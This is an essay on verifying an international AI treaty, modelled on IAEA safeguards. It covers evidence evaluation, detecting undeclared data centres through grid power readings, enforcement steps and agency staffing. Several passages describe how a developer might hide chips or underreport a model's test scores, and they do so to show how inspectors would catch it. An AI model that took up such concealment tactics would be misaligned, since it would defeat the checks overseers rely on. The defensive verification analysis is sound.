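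Governments could make such a commitment more useful by agreeing on definitions and listing the tasks they will not give to AI. They could state, for example, whether an AI system may declare that an attack is under way or may only pass the data to an officer. These public statements would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies specific claims to check against what they find. They would not show that governments were keeping the commitment. The Soviet Union, for example, made biological weapons after promising not to.

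A promise on nuclear launch may still be more credible than the Soviet one, because each government has its own reasons to keep it. A mistaken launch would invite retaliation against the country whose system had failed, whereas Soviet leaders expected their secret weapons to give them an advantage. But this holds only while a government trusts its leaders to survive long enough to respond. A government that expects a sudden strike on its capital may see automatic retaliation as safer, especially if new weapons shorten the warning time. Moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, as Kimball suggests, would help because leaders who don't have to decide within minutes have less reason to automate the decision.

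Crisis communication is the measure closest to existing practice. Besides their channel for AI incidents, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. That month, American and Chinese security experts proposed further safeguards for military AI, building on the 2024 pledge. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes the danger they had in mind, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the other government has only minutes to decide what has happened. A call might give that government a reason to wait, but the caller could be lying or might not know what the system had done. The line would therefore work best if both sides had already agreed what evidence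 to send with an explanation.

Perry World House thinks there may be more room for agreement on AI in nuclear weapons than on other nuclear or AI questions, and has begun a project to find measures that China and the United States might both accept. The number of similar promises gives this view some support. But governments may have found these promises easy to make because nobody has asked to check them. Asking to inspect even one launch switch would be a much better test of how far they agree.

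## Reaching a finding and responding to a violation

Inspections produce a lot of evidence, some of it contradictory, and the agency must decide what it shows. The IAEA does this roughly once a year for each state, in a process it calls state evaluation. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), analysts compare three kinds of information: what the state reports, what the IAEA collects itself (mainly through inspections), and everything else, from news articles to governments' tips about each other.

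Much of the outside information goes through a database called the Open Source Information System. Twice a day it takes in news, scientific papers, company announcements, social media posts and pictures that match a list of nuclear keywords. Software tags each item by country, facility and stage of fuel production, and ranks it by likely relevance. Each analyst covers a group of countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day confirming or discarding items.

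When the streams of information disagree, the IAEA asks the state to explain and, if necessary, give access. In February 2026, for example, it told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran replied the same day, repeating its position that normal inspections were impossible after the attacks on its sites.

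Each year, the IAEA draws a short formal conclusion about each state. A breakdown for 2024 by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, shows that the wording depends partly on which agreements the state has accepted.

| Agreement | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 61 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use; the search for undeclared material continues |
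| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small quantities | 15 | None |
| Voluntary offers by the nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material in the selected facilities stayed in peaceful use |
| Older agreements with states outside the NPT | 3 | Items under safeguards stayed in peaceful use |

Only the conclusion for the first 75 states covers completeness as well as correctness. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 75 states again received this conclusion for 2025, and 63 evaluations were still open. Baker counted 60 open evaluations for 2021. Nearly half of the states with both agreements have an open evaluation, so having one is not an accusation, but a state with something to hide would not stand out either.

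### Which IAEA tools could carry over

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses in state evaluation and looked for an AI counterpart to each. The ratings reflect technical difficulty, whether several countries would have to cooperate, who would want the tool, and how soon it could start.

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility | Krawec's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents, leaks and chip shipments | High | Independent researchers could build it without consent from states or developers |
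| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish more than the law requires, such as incidents and the results of attacks by their own testers | Medium | Developers already publish system cards, but the scheme depends on their willingness |
| Physical inventory listing | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, down to the cooling systems | Low | It needs a central body with the power to demand it |

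These ratings measure how easily someone could start using each tool, and the easiest tools tend to prove the least. Press releases and patents might reveal a new data centre, but not a model that a contractor had installed in a control room. A full hardware list would be much stronger evidence. It rates low mainly because no agency exists to demand it, and a treaty could create one. Until then the database is worth building, mostly because it would give a future agency several years of records to compare with the first declarations.

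### Four pieces of evidence that disagree

Suppose the developer in the sample declaration files its yearly return. It still has 90,000 chips, and model A still solves 3 of 40 tasks. The agency has gathered four pieces of evidence:

- Inspectors checked a random sample from the chip list and found every chip in its place.
- The site used an average of 140 megawatts over the summer. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates about 1 kilowatt for each H100 chip at work, plus 30–110% for cooling. At 30%, the declared chips would use 117 megawatts, and the other 23 could run nearly 18,000 more chips. At 56%, the declared chips would account for all of it.
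- The agency's own testers gave model A 40 new tasks of the same difficulty, and it solved 12. If nothing but luck separated the two tests, a gap this large would appear only about once in 50 times.
- An engineer told the agency in confidence that the company had trained model A further in the spring, on chips it rented abroad.

Hidden chips would explain only the electricity, and the engineer's story would explain only the test result. The agency therefore has to test several explanations, and more than one may be true.

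| Explanation | What inspectors should then find | What the agency would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The cooling is inefficient | The extra power rises and falls with the outdoor temperature | Hourly readings, with separate meters for chips and cooling |
| The site has chips that are not on the list | The extra power is steady in all weather, and more chips arrived than the list shows | Manufacturers' sales records and access to every hall |
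| The developer tested the model half-heartedly | The hash matches the one on file, and the score falls back to about 3 of 40 with the developer's tools | Full test logs, and a repeat of the test with both sets of tools |
| The developer trained the model further elsewhere | The hash has changed, and the score stays high even with the developer's tools | A new hash of the model in use, and all contracts for rented chips |
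| The engineer is mistaken or lying | The contracts and training records contradict the story | A second interview about details that records can confirm |

The agency should start with requests that take little effort and don't expose the engineer. Recomputing the hash is quick. If the agency asked for one supplier's records, the company could guess who had talked, so the agency should ask for every rental contract from the past year.

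Meters in each hall would help check the site's electricity use, because their readings have to add up to the site's total. Parshall compared two meters on either side of a transformer at the California Institute of Technology and found that they agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. Training repeats the same cycle of work, so the rhythm of the extra power may also reveal it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector for this rhythm but, for lack of real data-centre readings, tests it on simulated ones.

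Weak clues can add up if they come from independent sources. Suppose the agency believes that 2% of sites hide chips on this scale, and that steady extra power use is ten times as likely at such a site as at an honest one. Finding it raises the probability that the site is hiding chips to about 17%. If sales records then show unexplained deliveries, and these too are ten times as likely at a dishonest site, the probability rises to about 67%. But if the power readings and the sales records came from the same engineer, the sales records would add much less.

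If the developer refuses to provide the hash, the agency may never learn which explanation is right. The standard nuclear agreement lets the IAEA's board act in such cases without proof that a state diverted anything, if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The board used these words about Iran in June 2025. An AI treaty would need a narrower rule. Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, so the agency could otherwise report almost any country as unverifiable. The rule should apply only when a party has withheld something it agreed to provide.

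### Sites that nobody declared

The agency would learn about only one declared site by settling this case. To reach the conclusion that the IAEA reaches for 75 states, the agency would also have to search each country for undeclared sites.

The search would start from incomplete records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to a company, but the buildings it identified held only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a government search would probably find many more. Satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site just below that size could do 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three days and 10<sup>26</sup> in less than ten months.

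Parshall proposes searching for smaller sites through the electricity grid. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that could go unregistered under MIRI's draft treaty, use about 26 kilowatts with cooling, about as much as 20 American homes. They also run day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing time. In a sample of 796 buildings, only six used power as steadily. British Columbia is a good precedent. Cannabis growers there were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites of roughly this size. The power company found them by comparing readings along its lines, and cut the theft by over 80%.

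A careful operator would hide the chips in a factory or hospital that already uses a lot of power. In many of Parshall's scenarios, finding such sites in the United States would take around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the country's workplace safety agency makes. That is ten times the IAEA's worldwide total, so national inspectors would have to make most of the visits. For the first few years, an honest AI agency would probably have to describe its search in most large countries as unfinished.

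### From the director general to the Security Council

When IAEA staff cannot resolve an inconsistency, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The board decides by majority vote whether the state has broken its agreement, and no member has a veto. If it finds non-compliance, it reports the state to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state still does not comply, the board can also cut off technical help and demand the return of materials and equipment. Only the General Conference, where every member state has a vote, can suspend the state's membership privileges, and this requires a recommendation from the board and a two-thirds majority.

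Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the IAEA cannot impose stronger penalties itself. Only the Security Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto either measure.

| Step | Iran | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| The secret site becomes known | August 2002: an exiled opposition group reveals nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak | September 2007: Israel bombs a building near Deir ez-Zor |
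| Inspectors first visit | February 2003 | June 2008 |
| The director general reports the main findings | November 2003: Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years | May 2011: the building was "very likely" a reactor |
| The board finds non-compliance | September 2005 | June 2011 |
| The board reports the state to the Security Council | February 2006 | June 2011 |
| The Security Council responds | July 2006: demands that Iran stop enrichment. December 2006: first sanctions | No action |

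Iran's case took 52 months from the first revelation to the first sanctions. Most of this delay was deliberate. The board knew the main facts by November 2003, but Britain, France and Germany were negotiating a pause in Iran's enrichment and did not want to disrupt the talks. The delay also gave inspectors more access, because Iran voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003. The board's referral of Iran to the Security Council in February 2006 ended that extra access.

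Syria's case took 45 months, and the delay had no such benefit. Inspectors learned about the site only after Israel had destroyed it, and the United States did not share its intelligence until April 2008. By the time they visited, Syria had cleared the rubble and put up another building. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused further access. Baker notes that the board's finding led to little diplomacy because Syria was descending into civil war. In October 2025 the IAEA was still pursuing renewed inspections there, according to Global Issues' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025).

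More recent cases have not been faster. The IAEA first asked Iran about possible undeclared material at several other places in 2019, according to an IAEA (2025) report. The board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that in October 2026 director general Rafael Grossi was still urging Iran to let inspectors back in, 16 months after they had lost track of enriched uranium that they should check every month.

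An AI agency could not work at this pace. The 100,000-chip data centre discussed earlier can complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days and one of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in seven hours. It could have completed 55 of the larger runs in succession during the Iranian case. Copying a large model takes minutes, or a couple of hours on a slower connection. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* makes a similar comparison using "breakout time", the time between deciding to build a weapon and having one. The 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran's breakout time at about a year. Brundage thinks the equivalent time for some changes to an AI system could be hours or even seconds, though nobody knows yet.

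Scher and colleagues set much shorter deadlines in MIRI's draft treaty. A country that receives a complaint would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the treaty's executive council then ordered an inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Even if the council decided immediately, the data centre could complete about 20 banned runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in those six days.

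The agency would therefore need the power to halt a suspicious training run while it investigates. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, stopping 100,000 chips for six days would cost about $29 million. A treaty could compensate a developer that turned out to be innocent. How quickly the agency must act depends on the violation. A grid operator can cut a forbidden connection in a minute and end the danger from it, but no penalty can retrieve a model that someone has already copied.

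### When the violator has a veto

The United States and China lead in frontier AI, and both can veto any Security Council action. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that states with a veto can shield their allies as well as themselves. Chemical weapons provide examples of both. In 2021 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended some of Syria's membership rights, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia itself had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil recounts that the OPCW opened no official investigation into those allegations.

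MIRI's draft bypasses the Security Council but gives the United States and China a veto over surprise inspections. They would be the first members of the executive council, which would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either could block a visit to its own data centre. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is better: a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. However, no government has ever requested one, which suggests that a good procedure is not enough if governments are afraid to use it.

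The 2015 deal with Iran prevented permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block the return of UN sanctions. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was breaking it, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. An AI treaty could similarly make penalties automatic unless a majority voted to stop them. But Russia and China refused to recognise the returned sanctions, and an automatic penalty against the United States or China would also work only if other countries carried it out.

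Great powers have usually responded to a serious violation by giving up the agreement. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, five years of talks failed, and the United States withdrew. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an AI agreement that would rely on the threat of this response. States would use special features in their chips to prove compliance, and each would know that if it cheated, the others would probably stop complying too. This might deter a government that values the other side's restraint, but it would do little to deter one that expected to win the race that followed. A false alarm could also destroy the agreement.

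### Penalties short of the Security Council

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe steps for ambiguous cases. The agency would ask for an explanation, investigate the specific problem, demand closer checks, order a temporary halt at the data centre, and finally impose partial penalties. Small penalties are easier to agree on than large ones, and easier to reverse after a mistake. But a developer close to a breakthrough may treat small penalties as a business expense, or use each step to gain time. Fixed deadlines that automatically trigger the next step would help with the delays.

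The agency would also have to decide whom to penalise. In the case above, the company renting out its chips and the host government might both have been unaware of what the customer was training. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations, since they should notice violations sooner than an international inspector would. A company or government that stayed silent despite clear signs would then share the blame.

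Restricting access to foreign markets has worked in aviation. In January 2014 the US aviation regulator downgraded India's safety rating because the country's oversight fell short of international standards. Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until India regained its rating in April 2015. A large market such as the European Union could similarly refuse services from an AI developer that blocked inspections. But this would also hurt customers, including hospitals and banks that had come to depend on the model, and it would not affect a secret government project that sells nothing.

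Cutting off the supply of chips would reach government projects too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests trade restrictions, and chips that need a valid licence to run and can shut themselves down after a violation. Trade restrictions work slowly, because a developer could keep training for several years with the chips it already has. They have little force against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and they give China another reason to make its own. Licences that expire would act faster and need no new vote, but no major power would willingly depend on chips that a rival or a hacker might be able to switch off.

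At the extreme, MIRI's draft would let states sabotage or bomb data centres to stop the development of superintelligence, and would commit the other parties not to retaliate. A nuclear-armed state is unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory. Force can also make verification harder, as in Iran, where inspectors have not been able to account for the uranium since the strikes. Bombing a data centre would destroy the chips, but copies of the model might survive elsewhere.

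Brundage draws a broader lesson from Iran, where the bombing went ahead even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings. The United States and Israel disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, something inspectors cannot measure. An AI agency might likewise establish how many chips a country has without knowing whether a developer has switched off an important safeguard. Reliable findings would make a response easier to justify, but governments would still have to agree on what to do.

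### How long it takes to build an agency

The IAEA took 40 years to gain its present powers. Its Statute took effect in 1957, but its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. It extended them to large reactors in 1964 and to plants that make or reprocess fuel later in the decade. Agreements covering all of a state's nuclear material followed in the early 1970s, and the Additional Protocol in 1997.

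Governments can move faster when they want to. States negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, but after signing it in January 1993 they spent four years preparing the OPCW and had inspectors in the field within weeks of the treaty taking effect in April 1997. In 1991 IAEA inspectors reached Iraq about six weeks after the Security Council ordered it to disarm, but Iraq had just lost a war and could not bargain over the terms. An AI agency with willing members might therefore need four or five years after signature, or less if it began with voluntary trials.

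The staff need not be very large. Two resident inspectors at each of 50 large data centres would come to 100 people, or 150 with cover for leave and training. The US nuclear regulator places the same number at each power plant. Six people at each of ten developers, as METR has at Anthropic, would add 60, and three independent testing teams of 20 would add another 60. Perhaps 130 more could inspect control rooms, analyse data, interview staff, protect secrets and handle legal disputes. The total of 400 would be less than half the size of the IAEA's safeguards department, but it excludes the national inspectors who would search for undeclared sites.

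Finding the right people would be harder than paying for 400 posts. The agency would need chip engineers, statisticians, experts in industrial control systems who know what a command does to a circuit breaker, and people who can draw out a model's full ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. The 120 people in the testing and developer teams would equal more than 2% of that workforce. Companies can also pay far more than an international organisation.

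The agency could borrow staff from companies for a few years, which would also keep its skills current. But an inspector who expects to return to a developer may be reluctant to criticise it, and would learn its competitors' secrets. A ban on inspecting former employers and a waiting period before returning would reduce these risks, though they would put off some good candidates. Governments could also reject individual inspectors, as they do at the IAEA. Most of the world's frontier expertise is in the United States and China, so the agency might struggle to find people both would accept.

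AI could do some of the work, such as reading logs and repeating tests, much faster than people. Brundage suggests developing AI auditors that are capable and credible. But the best models would come from the companies under inspection, and China would have little reason to trust an American model's report on a Chinese data centre. The agency could give the same evidence to American and Chinese models and have its own staff investigate wherever their answers differed.
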